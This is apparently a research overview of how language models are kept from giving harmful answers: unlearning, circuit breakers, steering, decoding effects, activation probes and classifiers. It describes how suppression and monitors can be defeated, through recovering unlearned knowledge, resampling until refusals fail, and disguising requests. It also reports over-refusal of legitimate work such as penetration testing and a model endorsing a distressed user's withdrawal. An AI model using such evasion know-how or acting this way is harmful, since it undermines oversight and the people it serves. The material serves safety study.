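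The models' general knowledge fell slightly, but their scores dropped a lot in virology and computer security, which are closely related to the suppressed material. The drop extended even to introductory material, though the models kept their knowledge of college-level biology and computer science. Li and colleagues didn't apply RMU to chemistry because they were unsure whether the benefit would outweigh the damage.

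Suppressing SAE features doesn't clearly avoid side effects, since Farrell and colleagues found that clamping several features at once caused side effects similar to or larger than RMU's.

Multiple-choice scores are also an indirect measure of harmful output. A low score could mean that the model lacks the knowledge or that it no longer responds sensibly to the questions. When Farrell and colleagues applied RMU to gemma-2b-it, the model answered "A" to 62 per cent of the questions, up from 25 per cent. A model that always answered "A" would score about 25 per cent whatever it knew, if the correct answers were spread evenly.

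Zou and colleagues measured the harmful-answer rate for this kind of training by replacing the loss in their own method with RMU's and training on general harmful text. Mistral-7B's average rate over six attacks was 2.8 per cent with the RMU loss and 7.0 per cent with their original cosine loss. But the RMU loss did more damage to ordinary conversation, with an MT-Bench score of 7.1 instead of 7.5. Training Llama-3-8B with the RMU loss did not converge.

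### How deep the unlearning goes

Li and colleagues reported two signs that the knowledge was hard to recover. Linear probes trained on the activations of RMU models picked the right answers only slightly more often than chance. An automated attack that succeeded against the original Yi-34B within 50 steps still produced gibberish from the RMU version after 2,500 steps. But they tried the attack on only one prompt per subject, and they cautioned that a method that changes three layers may hide knowledge more than it removes it.

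In *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, Arditi and Chughtai (2024) compared the residual streams of the original Zephyr-7B and its RMU version at the last token of hazardous prompts. The streams were similar up to layer 8, where the training had applied its loss, and then differed sharply. The norm of the RMU model's stream also jumped at that layer. Arditi and Chughtai conclude that the RMU model mostly works by flooding the stream with "junk".

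Counteracting the junk inside the model made it write coherent text again and restored about 71 per cent of the accuracy it had lost in biology and 45 per cent in computer security. Based on Li and colleagues' figures, it would then score about 54 per cent in biology and 35 per cent in computer security.

The rest of the loss remained, so RMU also does something more lasting. Arditi and Chughtai suspect that, after training, neurons that used to contribute knowledge about hazardous subjects write junk instead, so removing the junk would not bring that knowledge back. Their first attempts to check this were inconclusive, and the analysis was a few days' work on one pair of models.

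*Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* found the same pattern. RMU's biology score rose substantially after an internal edit. Random edits had no significant effect, so the recovery did not come from disturbing the model in general. Two of the other unlearning methods tested, GradDiff and NPO-ILU, showed no confirmed recovery.

Further training on a small amount of harmless text can also undo unlearning. This matters most for open models, which anyone can modify, and for services that let customers train their own versions. Someone who can only send prompts cannot edit the model's residual stream or weights, so the junk activity that unlearning produces in the stream stays in place.

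For the same reason, suppression has not necessarily failed just because the knowledge can be recovered. If the junk prevents the model from writing anything usable, the model gives no harmful answer, even though the knowledge is still in its weights. But the operator then relies on the junk appearing every time. If the training fails to trigger it on a hazardous question, the model still has much of the knowledge needed to answer.

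### What the model writes instead

A capped model usually stays fluent. In one of Lu and colleagues' test conversations, a user told Qwen to act as an information broker who deals in insider trading. The model gave unethical advice without capping, but when capped it still accepted the role and either pointed the user to legal alternatives or refused.

Steering along the same axis had a similar effect. When a Llama model was prompted to be an eco-extremist, its suggestions for action against a business included vandalism and cyberattacks before steering and a boycott after it. The steered models usually answered the question harmlessly, and outright refusals rose slightly in only some models.

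Capping also helped in conversations that contained no jailbreak. Lu and colleagues had Llama talk to a simulated user who was in distress and withdrawing from other people. The component along the axis fell during the conversation, and Llama eventually endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. When they replayed the same messages with capping, Llama responded to the signs of serious distress by suggesting contact with others. These are single conversations, so they don't show how often capping prevents harmful answers.

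Redirection is useful to ordinary users because they still get an answer. It also makes checking harder, because harmful and harmless answers can both be fluent and on topic, so the judge has to assess the content. In the remaining quarter to a third of cases, capping fails without any sign that it has.

Circuit breakers more often make the model produce nonsense. Zou and colleagues report that, during an attack, the model commonly starts a harmful answer and then switches to meaningless text before it reveals anything dangerous. The timing depends on the prompt. In several tests, the researchers supplied the opening words of a harmful answer, and the residual stream changed while the model was still processing them. When they disguised the key word in one of these tests, Mistral's stream changed only after the model had started generating text.

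An answer can thus begin with harmful content and end with useless text. Whether it counts as harmful depends on how much the model wrote before the switch and how the judge treats incomplete instructions. The answer contains little of value if the switch comes after the opening sentence, but could include most of a recipe if it comes after the third of four steps.

The effect is easy to detect inside the model because the residual stream vector often becomes much longer when the circuit breaker acts, although the training objective doesn't require this. Zou and colleagues suggest that an operator could use a probe to catch this, stop the answer and show a message instead of the nonsense. They also propose training harmful states towards a refusal direction or the end token's embedding, but did not test either.

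RMU produces nonsense from the start of an answer. Arditi and Chughtai asked the original and RMU versions of Zephyr about a mutation that makes influenza resistant to an antiviral drug. The original named one, while the RMU version wrote "The" twice and then blank lines. This may be because RMU's random vector dominates the final stream, so the token scores depend mostly on that vector, which is the same for every hazardous prompt. The output would then resemble that of a model with biases whose stream has been zeroed.

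Nonsense answers are safe but don't help people with a legitimate reason to ask, such as doctors who need to know which influenza strains resist treatment. If the model refused instead, they would know to look elsewhere. Li and colleagues suggest that developers give most users the RMU model and let approved researchers use the original.

The model can also give fluent but false answers. After Arditi and Chughtai counteracted the junk, Zephyr answered the influenza question by stating that no such mutation is known. Both a doctor and someone looking for dangerous information would get a false answer that reads like a true one.

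## Can sampling and continued writing bring harmful content back?

Suppression usually makes a harmful answer less likely but not impossible, because softmax gives every token with a finite score a probability above zero. Sampling can therefore pick a token that suppression has made unlikely, and the model then continues from that token. But the decoder works only from the model's probabilities, so it can't produce instructions that the model has no trace of, except by an extremely unlikely coincidence.

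### A token that falls from rank 1 to rank 60

Suppose the edit moves the first token of a harmful answer from most probable to sixtieth most probable. The token's chance of appearing then depends on the decoding rule and on how the model distributes probability across the other tokens.

In this made-up example, the confident model gives the token a probability of 0.05 per cent, the 59 tokens ranked above it a total of 97 per cent, and the top 100 tokens a total of 98.5 per cent. The uncertain model gives the token 0.4 per cent, the 59 tokens above it 80 per cent, and the top 100 tokens 92 per cent.

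| Decoding rule | Chance in the confident model | Chance in the uncertain model |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0 | 0 |
| Full sampling | 0.05% | 0.40% |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-k, k = 100 | 0.051% | 0.43% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 0 | 0.44% |

Trimming can slightly raise the chance of a token that survives it, because the remaining probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. Top-k sampling with k = 50 excludes any token ranked below 50th at any temperature, because temperature doesn't change the order of the tokens. Top-p sampling with p = 0.9 excludes a token only while the tokens ranked above it hold at least 90 per cent of the probability. A higher temperature spreads the probability out, so it can bring an excluded token back into the top-p set if the software applies temperature before trimming.

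Excluding one token doesn't exclude the content, though, because the same answer might also start with a token at rank 40. In the uncertain model, every rule in the table except greedy decoding could pick that token.

### The chance of a whole answer

The probability of a continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated given the tokens before it. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, write it as:

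P(y_1, …, y_m | x) = P(y_1 | x) · P(y_2 | y_1, x) · … · P(y_m | y_1, …, y_(m−1), x)

Before suppression, if each token in a 20-token harmful continuation has a probability of 0.9, sampling produces that exact text about 12 per cent of the time (0.9^20).

If suppression lowers only the first token's probability, to 0.01, and the other 19 stay at 0.9, the chance becomes:

0.01 × 0.9^19 ≈ 0.00135

That is about once in 740 draws. If suppression instead lowers every token to 0.5, the chance becomes:

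0.5^20 ≈ 0.00000095

That is about once in a million draws. Roughly halving every token's probability protects against this exact text far better than almost eliminating the first token.

Greedy decoding gives the opposite result. It would write the answer with the halved probabilities every time, because a token with a probability of 0.5 is the most probable one unless another token ties with it. It never writes the answer whose first token has a probability of 0.01 if another token is more probable, so a test that uses only greedy decoding could pass a model that leaks once in 740 samples.

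The one-in-a-million figure is also misleading, because many wordings can express the same content and their probabilities add up. Suppose that at each of the 20 steps, the other half of the probability goes to a synonym that works just as well. The model is then certain to write one of 2^20 (about a million) wordings, each with a probability of about one in a million. The lower token probabilities would reflect a wider choice of words and no loss of content. Likewise, if five different openings each had a probability of 0.01 and led to the harmful answer as often as before, the chance of that answer would rise from 0.00135 to about 0.0068.

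### Repeated draws

If a harmful answer has probability p on each draw and the draws are independent, the chance of at least one in n draws is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each independent draw has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one is about 9.5 per cent in 1,000 draws, 63 per cent in 10,000 and 99.995 per cent in 100,000. Repeated draws can happen without an attacker, since a popular service may answer similar requests from many people. At this rate, a million draws a day would produce about 100 harmful answers.

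An average rate of harmful answers doesn't show how the risk is distributed across prompts. A rate of 1 in 10,000 could mean that every prompt has that chance of producing a harmful answer, or that one prompt in a hundred has a chance of 1 in 100 and the others have none. In the second case, someone who repeats a risky prompt 100 times has about a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Rates too low to observe in a practical number of draws need separate methods of estimation.

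### Sampling from unlearned models

Scholten and colleagues compared greedy decoding with sampling on a Llama 2 model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. With greedy decoding, the training appeared to have worked, but sampled answers still contained the right names. For 38 per cent of the questions, the samples could not rule out a leak rate above 10 per cent. Scholten and colleagues also gave harmful requests to three small models that had not gone through unlearning, and the sampled answers were on average more toxic than the greedy ones.

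Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured how leakage grows with the number of answers sampled. They took 200 answers per question and calculated the expected score of the most revealing answer among a random k of them. With a yes-or-no score, this is the chance that at least one of the k answers reveals the fact. If 2 of the 200 answers reveal it, a random sample of 64 has about a 54 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

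In one test, a small Llama model learned facts about invented authors, was trained to forget them, and was then asked about them. The table gives the average chance that at least one answer revealed the relevant fact, at a temperature of 1 and without trimming. NPO, BLUR-NPO and RULE-GradDiff are unlearning methods, and Reisizadeh and colleagues developed RULE-GradDiff.

| Model | 1 answer | 16 answers | 128 answers |
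|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 72.3% | 88.6% |
| Trained again without the facts | 16.9% | 44.7% | 62.2% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 55.8% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 37.3% | 55.2% |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.1% | 1.1% | 4.1% |

The second row is the baseline for the others. That model never saw the facts, yet at least one of its 128 answers matched in 62.2 per cent of cases, presumably by guessing. In another test, a model was asked which number would replace bus route 666 to the Polish town of Hel. It had never seen the news report, but it gave the right answer, 669, in at least one of 64 samples. Only leakage above the baseline is evidence that forgotten knowledge has come back, which for NPO at 128 answers is about 12 points.

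A short fact is much easier to guess than a set of working instructions, so repeated sampling should produce fewer false alarms for long harmful answers. However, the judge then has to decide how much of the harmful content each answer contains.

RULE-GradDiff repeatedly samples from the model during training and adds the most revealing answers to the material to be forgotten, so it also trains against wordings that the original material lacks. The resulting model's leakage rate is well below that of the model that never saw the facts, so the method must also make correct guesses less likely.

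Reisizadeh and colleagues also sampled from a version of Zephyr-7B trained with RMU, which fills the residual stream with junk on hazardous subjects. They asked for free-form answers to biology questions from the WMDP test and had another model judge whether the answers revealed the correct option. With temperature and top-p both at 0.2, they found almost no leakage however many answers they drew. With both at 1.0, leakage rose clearly with the number of answers, so the junk evidently doesn't block every sample. A version trained with NPO produced gibberish at every setting, and the judge found no leakage in its answers.

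For most models and tests, top-p affected leakage more than temperature did. On the invented authors, leakage hardly grew with more draws at a top-p of 0.2, even at a temperature of 1.0. This makes sense because a top-p of 0.2 keeps only the top token whenever that token has a probability of at least 0.2, so sampling becomes greedy. But leakage did grow with more draws at a top-p of 1.0 and a temperature of 0.2. Dividing the logits by 0.2 raises the ratio between two probabilities to the fifth power, so a token ten times less likely than the top one becomes 100,000 times less likely. The leaks at that setting therefore probably came from tokens that were close to the top before this scaling, rather than from tokens at rank 60.

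### Sampling from models trained to refuse

More studies have varied the decoding settings of ordinary safety-trained models, where training has made harmful answers unlikely and the residual stream is left unedited. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, tested seven open models on 2,650 harmful and harmless prompts. They found the prompts that each model refused under greedy decoding, then drew ten answers to each at a temperature of 2.0. On average, the models still refused 91.9 per cent of these prompts on a single draw.

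Depending on the model, between 14.5 and 38.2 per cent of the refused prompts got at least one coherent answer that wasn't a refusal among their ten answers. If every refused prompt had the same 8.1 per cent chance of losing its refusal on each draw, about 57 per cent would lose it at least once in ten draws. The lower observed figures suggest that failures cluster on certain prompts, although incoherent answers may account for some of the 8.1 per cent. These figures don't measure how often the models gave harmful answers, because an answer that isn't a refusal can be harmless and the models also refused some harmless prompts.

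Howard and colleagues' remedy starts each answer with greedy decoding. If the opening matches a known refusal, the software finishes the greedy answer and returns it. Otherwise, it discards the opening and samples from the original prompt. This raised the share of refusals preserved to 98.3 per cent and cut the share of prompts that drew at least one coherent non-refusal in ten answers to between 1.5 and 11.9 per cent. In a faster version, a probe on the residual stream at the last prompt token predicts whether the greedy answer will be a refusal, with an AUC above 0.99. Neither version helps when the greedy answer is harmful.

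Higher temperatures don't always make a model's output more harmful, partly because they also make it incoherent. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested a version of OLMo-3-7B at different temperatures, with top-p at 0.9. On one set of prompts, at temperatures from 0 to 1.0, between 3.0 and 3.9 per cent of the model's answers were unsafe. The share rose to 8.3 per cent at 1.3, then fell to 5.7 per cent at 1.6, where another measure showed that the output had broken down.

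Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four open models, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. The judge's verdict changed between seeds for 5 to 12 per cent of prompts at temperature 0 and 13 to 24 per cent at temperature 1.0. Larsen attributes the changes at temperature 0 to numerical differences between runs and to inconsistent judging. Although outcomes for individual prompts were less predictable at temperature 1.0, the models fully complied least often at that temperature, in 3.0 per cent of answers.

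Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, seem more sensitive to temperature. In *SafeChain* (2025), a safety score for one DeepSeek model fell from 30 to below 20 per cent as the temperature rose to 1.2. In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026), two safety-trained models gave harmful answers to a set of jailbreaks much more often above a temperature of 0.8. In both studies, top-p and top-k mattered less than temperature, unlike in the unlearning tests. This may be because the studies tried different ranges, since lowering top-p from 1.0 to 0.9 leaves many tokens available, while lowering it to 0.2 often leaves only one.

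*Code Red!* (2025) automatically searched for the decoding settings that would make ten models most harmful on programming tasks, and found that changing them had little effect. The search ran for only ten steps per model.

An operator can't assume that any of these effects will be the same size in a capped or steered model. The results depend heavily on the harmful token's rank, and refusal training and activation edits may leave it at very different ranks.

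### How written text carries a topic past the edit

In the 20-token example with a rare first token, the later tokens kept their probability of 0.9. Whether this is realistic depends on how the model responds to its own text. Each token the model writes enters the network again at the first layer, and the layers below the edit process it normally. So even if the edit removed the topic when the model produced a word, that word brings the topic back into the lower layers at the next step.

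An edit that stays active during generation also applies to the residual stream of each new token. But a token that names a dangerous substance may still carry information about the substance's chemical properties and usual context in directions the edit doesn't change, and later layers can use that information to continue the answer.

In one example from Reisizadeh and colleagues, greedy decoding of an unlearned model never picked the first sensitive token, the digit "1". When sampling picked it, the model became much more confident in the sensitive tokens that followed, including "3" and "years", so the suppression had mainly made the answer hard to start.

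The same feedback can strengthen a refusal. Under greedy decoding, 87 of the 91 refusals that Qwen2.5-7B gave to one set of harmful prompts began with "I'm sorry, but I", and a refusal naturally follows those words. When Howard and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 2, 43 per cent of answers departed from the greedy opening within four tokens, and about half of those no longer matched any known refusal. In the residual stream, SAE features linked to refusal were active less often in the first few tokens than at a temperature of 1, while comparison features did not change. Because high temperature acts only in the decoder, this change in the stream must have come through the sampled words.

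Harmful text that has already been written can also trigger suppression. Circuit breakers disrupt the stream when the model processes harmful text, whether a user or the model wrote it, so a harmful opening makes disruption more likely. The later tokens would then not stay at 0.9. A method that acts only on the prompt or the first few tokens lacks this safeguard.

### Endogenous steering resistance

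The text a model has already written can also bring it back to its original subject while an edit is still pushing it away. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, call this endogenous steering resistance. They put 38 everyday questions, such as how to organise a closet or calculate a probability, to five models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. During each answer, they steered the model towards an unrelated subject by adding an SAE feature's output vector to the residual stream at every generated token. In Llama-3.3-70B, they did this at layer 33 of 80.

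Weak steering had little effect, and strong steering produced gibberish. For each feature, the researchers therefore looked for a strength at which the model's first attempt at an answer averaged 30 out of 100. Another language model split each answer into attempts wherever the text explicitly started over, for example with "wait, that's not right", and scored each attempt.

In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was asked how to calculate a probability while being steered with a feature about positions of the human body. It began with instructions for standing and sitting, which scored 0. With the steering still on, it then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave an explanation of probability that scored 75.

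The main measure is the share of all answers in which the model starts over and improves its score. For Llama-3.3-70B, this was 3.8 per cent of 4,877 answers. It started over in 7.4 per cent, and about half of those restarts improved the score. The four smaller models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all had rates below 1 per cent. The experiment doesn't show whether size, architecture or training explains the difference. None of the models started over in 7,892 answers without steering. The measure misses any answer that drifts back to the subject without an explicit restart.

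The result didn't depend on SAE features. When the researchers steered Llama-3.3-70B with vectors taken from its activations on random Wikipedia article titles, 3.6 per cent of 278 answers recovered.

McKenzie and colleagues ran two controls to find out how much of the recovery came from the text. In the prefilling control, they gave the model the first 500 to 2,000 characters of off-topic answers written under steering and had it continue them without steering. The model started over in 7.0 to 13.5 per cent of cases, and about 95 per cent of these restarts improved the answer. With steering on, the same prompts led to restarts in only 2 to 3 per cent of cases, and about half of those improved the answer. Off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, even if the model doesn't detect the steering vector. Steering makes restarts rarer and less likely to improve the answer.

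The matched-prefix control tested why the model stays on the subject after it restarts. It used 447 successful recoveries and scored only the text written under steering.

| Text written under steering | Average score |
|---|---|
| With no opening supplied | 8.7 |
| After an on-topic opening supplied by the researchers | 30.4 |
| After the model's own correction | 54.5 |

The supplied openings came from unsteered answers and were as long as the text that followed the model's corrections. They raised the score by about 22 points, compared with about 46 for the model's own corrections, so recent on-topic text accounts for about half of the improvement. The words of the correction may help more than ordinary on-topic text, or other mechanisms inside the model may contribute. The gap may also partly reflect selection, because the 447 recoveries were chosen for having improved, unlike the continuations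 of the supplied openings.

To look for an internal mechanism, McKenzie and colleagues compared the model's activations on correctly paired questions and answers with its activations on shuffled pairs, and identified 26 SAE features. When they set all 26 to zero during steering, the share of answers that started over fell from 7.4 to 5.5 per cent, and the share that recovered fell from 3.8 to 2.8 per cent. When they instead ablated random features with similar activity, the recovery rate was 4.2 per cent, no lower than without ablation.

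These features therefore contribute to recovery, but most recovery remained without them. Their role is also unclear, since only about half were more active on off-topic text. On 20 new questions, ablating all 26 features lowered the recovery rate from 5.0 to 3.8 per cent, a difference of roughly three answers out of about 240 in each condition.

Operators can also change the rate through the prompt. When the researchers told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and return to the subject after any digression, it started over in 31.7 per cent of answers and recovered in 14.8 per cent.

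All the steering in these experiments was towards irrelevant subjects. McKenzie and colleagues state that they did not test steering towards harmful content, and note that the same behaviour might interfere with steering meant to prevent harm. If an operator steers a model away from a user's dangerous request, the model could return to that request. The 3.8 per cent rate is not an estimate of how often this would happen.

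Models may restart less often under safety steering. The researchers excluded abstract features, such as one for rejecting a request diplomatically, because models rarely treat the effects of steering with them as a mistake. A polite refusal is also a normal reply to a dangerous question, so a model should be less likely to start over after one than after a paragraph about body positions in an answer about probability.

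## What actually stops generation?

Suppressing the residual stream does not end an answer, because the generation loop runs in the serving software, outside the network, and normally doesn't check the activations. Until the answer ends, the model may still return to a dangerous subject.

### Forcing the end token

To force the end token, the software sets every other token's logit to minus infinity before softmax. Since exp(−∞) is 0, the end token's probability becomes:

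p_end = exp(z_end) / (exp(z_end) + 0 + … + 0) = 1

This holds for any finite score z_end and any temperature, so greedy and sampling decoders both pick the end token. The mask works equally well whether or not the residual stream is suppressed.

Adding a bonus to the end token's logit does not guarantee that generation stops. In a zeroed model without biases, a bonus of 20 points makes the end token almost certain. But if a model is in the middle of a confident answer and the end token's logit is 30 points below the top token's, the same bonus still leaves it 10 points behind, with a probability of less than 1 in 20,000.

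The mask also depends on the software treating the chosen token as a signal to stop. If a model has several end tokens and the software checks for only one, forcing a different one doesn't end generation. A minimum-length setting can conflict with the mask because it bans the end token early in the answer. If both apply, every logit is minus infinity and softmax divides zero by zero.

### Breaking the loop or cancelling the request

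The software can also break the loop by not running the model again. No further token of that answer can then appear, whatever the activations contain. But if the software is generating several answers to the same prompt in parallel, each has its own loop, so the others can continue. An agent program, which calls a model repeatedly to carry out a task, may also treat the unfinished answer as an error and send the request again.

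Cancelling a request stops the generation loop from outside, for example when a user presses a stop button or a monitoring system messages the server. The cancellation takes effect only once the server receives the message and acts on it. If that takes half a second and the model generates 80 tokens a second, the answer grows by another 40 tokens.

Forcing the end token, breaking the loop and cancelling all leave earlier output in place. Chat services usually stream an answer, sending each piece to the user as the model writes it. If generation stops after 300 tokens, those 300 tokens are still on the user's screen. The service can delete them from the page, but the user may already have copied them.

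Tool calls are harder to undo. A model uses a tool by writing a command, which the software reads and carries out. Ending the answer afterwards doesn't unsend an email or restore a deleted file, so the software has to check the command before running it. In August 2026, OpenAI described a monitoring setup for models with access to tools, in which classifiers read the activations at every sampled token and pass possible problems to automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the activity, and by then the software may have run many commands.

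### Withholding text until it passes a check

If the software holds the complete answer until a classifier approves it, no unchecked text reaches the user, and a hazard in the last sentence can block the whole answer. This design is also safer than streaming if the classifier crashes, because the software releases nothing without approval. With streaming, a crash could let the rest of the answer through unchecked.

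Holding back an answer until a classifier has checked it blocks harmful output only when the classifier detects it, and users have to wait. At 80 tokens a second, a 2,000-token answer takes 25 seconds to generate. Tool calls must be held back too, because otherwise the software can carry out commands before the check is complete.

Releasing an answer in checked pieces shortens the wait, but a piece can look harmless until the next one completes it. Another compromise is to stream normally and pause only when something looks suspicious, though the user has already received the text before the pause. NeuralTrust, which sells AI security products, says OpenAI's GPT-5.6 works this way, with a signal from the activations pausing the stream and a separate check determining whether to block the answer or resume it.

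### Stopping an answer with a probe

The generation loop does not check activations, but a probe can add that check. The probe scores the residual stream at each token, and when the score crosses a threshold, the software ends the answer or calls a slower, more accurate classifier.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe such a system at Anthropic. It looks for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe combines the activations from every layer into one score per token, and the software keeps a running average:

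average_t = α · score_t + (1 − α) · average_(t−1)

Averaging prevents one odd token from ending a harmless answer, but it also delays the stop. Suppose α is 1/16, the threshold is 0, and the score jumps from a steady −4 to a steady +4 when harmful text begins. The average crosses the threshold only at the eleventh harmful token.

Training the probe poses another problem, because each label covers a whole conversation. Two conversations can share a harmless opening before one of them turns harmful. An ordinary training loss would push the probe towards a 50 per cent estimate of harm throughout that opening. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight each token's error by how harmful the probe currently rates it:

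w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j / τ)

Here z_t is the score averaged over 16 tokens, and τ is 1. A token that scores 3 gets about 400 times the weight of one that scores −3, so the probe can score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. A confident false alarm also gets a large weight, which suits a system where one flag blocks everything after it.

In the final system, a high probe score sends the conversation to a separate classifier, a fine-tuned version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores, giving the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5 per cent of the traffic to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05 per cent of requests. This is an upper limit on the rate of false alarms, since some flags were presumably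 correct.

The researchers also paid people to attack this system and three others. They counted an attack as serious if it got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions and each of those answers had at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| Safeguard | Relative computing cost | Serious attacks found | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
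| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is clear, but the security improvement is less clear. At the rate found for the two-classifier system, 198,000 attempts would produce about 1.7 serious attacks on average, so finding only one could easily be chance. The systems also protected different Claude models. The first version of the method, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model and refused an extra 0.38 per cent of conversations.

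In a separate test on about 7,000 recorded attack attempts, a probe on all layers let through about 1.4 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it at any point in the answer, and they acknowledge that this may undercount successful attacks. If the answer is streamed and the flag comes after the harmful part, the user has already received that part.

### Stopping before the answer starts

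A probe that reads only the prompt can flag a request before any text is sent. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work that informed Google's deployment of probes against misuse in its Gemini models. The researchers trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks and compared them with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model instructed to do the same job.

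| Test prompts | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks disguised by another model missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| False alarms on ordinary coding requests | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |

The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run, but its false-alarm rate of 0.7 per cent is high for stopping requests directly. If 100 in a million requests were attacks, the probe would catch about 91 of them and also stop about 7,000 ordinary requests. Kramár and colleagues therefore tested sending uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash. When 8 per cent of prompts were passed on, the combined error was lower than for either method alone, though the uncertainty was large.

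How well a probe detects attacks depends heavily on how it combines its scores across tokens. A linear probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99.1 per cent of the attacks in very long prompts, where the harmful request is a tiny share of the text. If 50 consecutive tokens score +5 and the other 900,000 score −1, the average is almost exactly −1. The better probe takes the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens, which in this example is +5.

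A check on the prompt can't catch a harmful answer to a request that looked harmless. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), activation classifiers can stop unsafe answers from the two larger GPT-5.6 models while they are being generated. The cyber safeguards on the largest model block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. This figure doesn't measure what share of attacks the safeguards catch or how many of the blocks are mistakes. OpenAI expects some harmless requests to trigger the safeguards and lets users retry on a less capable model.

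Similar designs appear in newer models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 screens activations first, and a classifier then makes the final decision, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Anthropic's classifiers also block legitimate penetration testing, in which security staff attack their own systems to find weaknesses.

Stopping an agent can interrupt a task halfway. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes monitors that check a model's reasoning and actions and halt activity that may be unauthorised. If a monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue. Elsewhere, such as in programs that call the model directly, the task ends.

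### Building the switch into the model

Feng, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Transformer*, propose putting the safety decision inside the network. They added a module halfway up Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model. An encoder reads the whole prompt and computes a score z_0, which sets a single safety bit:

s = 1 if z_0 > 0, otherwise s = 0

The module turns the bit and some random bits that vary the wording into a vector, which the upper layers read through attention. Feng and colleagues first trained the encoder on 36,000 prompts to separate safe from unsafe ones. They then trained the upper layers on 9,000 harmless prompts, each with a helpful answer for s = 1 and a refusal for s = 0. Because the prompt was the same in both cases, the model had to learn to use the bit to choose between answering and refusing.

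The switch works well. With the bit set to 0 by hand, the model refused all 450 test requests, of which 250 were safe and 200 unsafe. With the bit set to 1, it behaved much like the original model, answering 95.2 per cent of the safe requests and refusing 39.0 per cent of the unsafe ones.

Setting the bit automatically is harder. When it was set this way, the model refused 99.5 per cent of the unsafe requests but answered only about 32 per cent of the safe ones. For instance, it refused to explain how to "kill" a Python process. The safe requests in this test were written to resemble unsafe ones, so the model would probably refuse a smaller share of ordinary requests.

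On three sets of harmful questions, the average harmful-answer rate fell from 24.1 to about 2.2 per cent. But one kind of attack on one set still succeeded 18.6 to 20.4 per cent of the time, compared with 5.8 per cent for a model that Feng and colleagues trained only on the helpful answers. The change also lowered the model's score on school maths problems from 36.1 to 24.0 per cent.

When the bit s is 0, the model still generates a refusal, and the loop runs until the model outputs the end token. The encoder sets s from the prompt and s then stays fixed, so it can't switch to 0 if the answer later turns harmful. An operator could have the software return a fixed message whenever s is 0, without starting the loop. That would guarantee a harmless reply to every request classified as unsafe, but it wouldn't reduce the number of safe requests refused.

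In the circuit-breaker paper, Zou and colleagues suggest training harmful states towards the end token's embedding, which would let the model end its own answer partway through. This is untested and might not work directly, because they changed the stream at layers 10 and 20, and later layers would still process the new state. Many models also use different vectors to read a token in and to score it at the output, so a stream that resembles the end token's embedding need not give that token a high score.

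Even if the end token became more likely, generation could continue. If the end token had a probability of 0.3 at each harmful step, about 2.8 per cent of sampled answers would continue for at least ten more tokens. A greedy decoder would never stop if another token always had a higher probability. Software could avoid this by ending generation when the end token's probability rises suddenly.

### Missed hazards and damaged answers

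When a probe misses a harmful answer, the user gets it at full quality because the model is intact. When suppression only partly works, the answer may contain errors and still be dangerous. A recipe for an explosive with one wrong quantity might fail, or it might injure the person who tries it and anyone nearby. A judge that checks for correct instructions could label such an answer harmless.

Attacks can make this difference less clear, because disguising a request to get past a classifier may also make the model less capable. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, one disguise lowered Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74.2 per cent to 49 per cent, and another lowered it to 32.3 per cent.

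In Zou and colleagues' tests, circuit breakers did better on average than probes that end the answer, though not against every attack. Without an attack, Mistral-7B's harmful-answer rate was 4.9 per cent with circuit breakers and 12.5 per cent with a nonlinear probe. But the probe did better against hand-written jailbreaks (5.2 per cent, compared with 6.8 per cent for circuit breakers) and attacks on the input vectors (13.0 per cent, compared with 15.7 per cent).

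An operator can use both suppression and a probe, as Zou and colleagues suggest. If each missed 10 per cent of harmful requests independently, only 1 per cent would get past both. But they may well miss the same requests, because both depend on how the model represents harm. Suppression can also change the activations that the probe was trained on.

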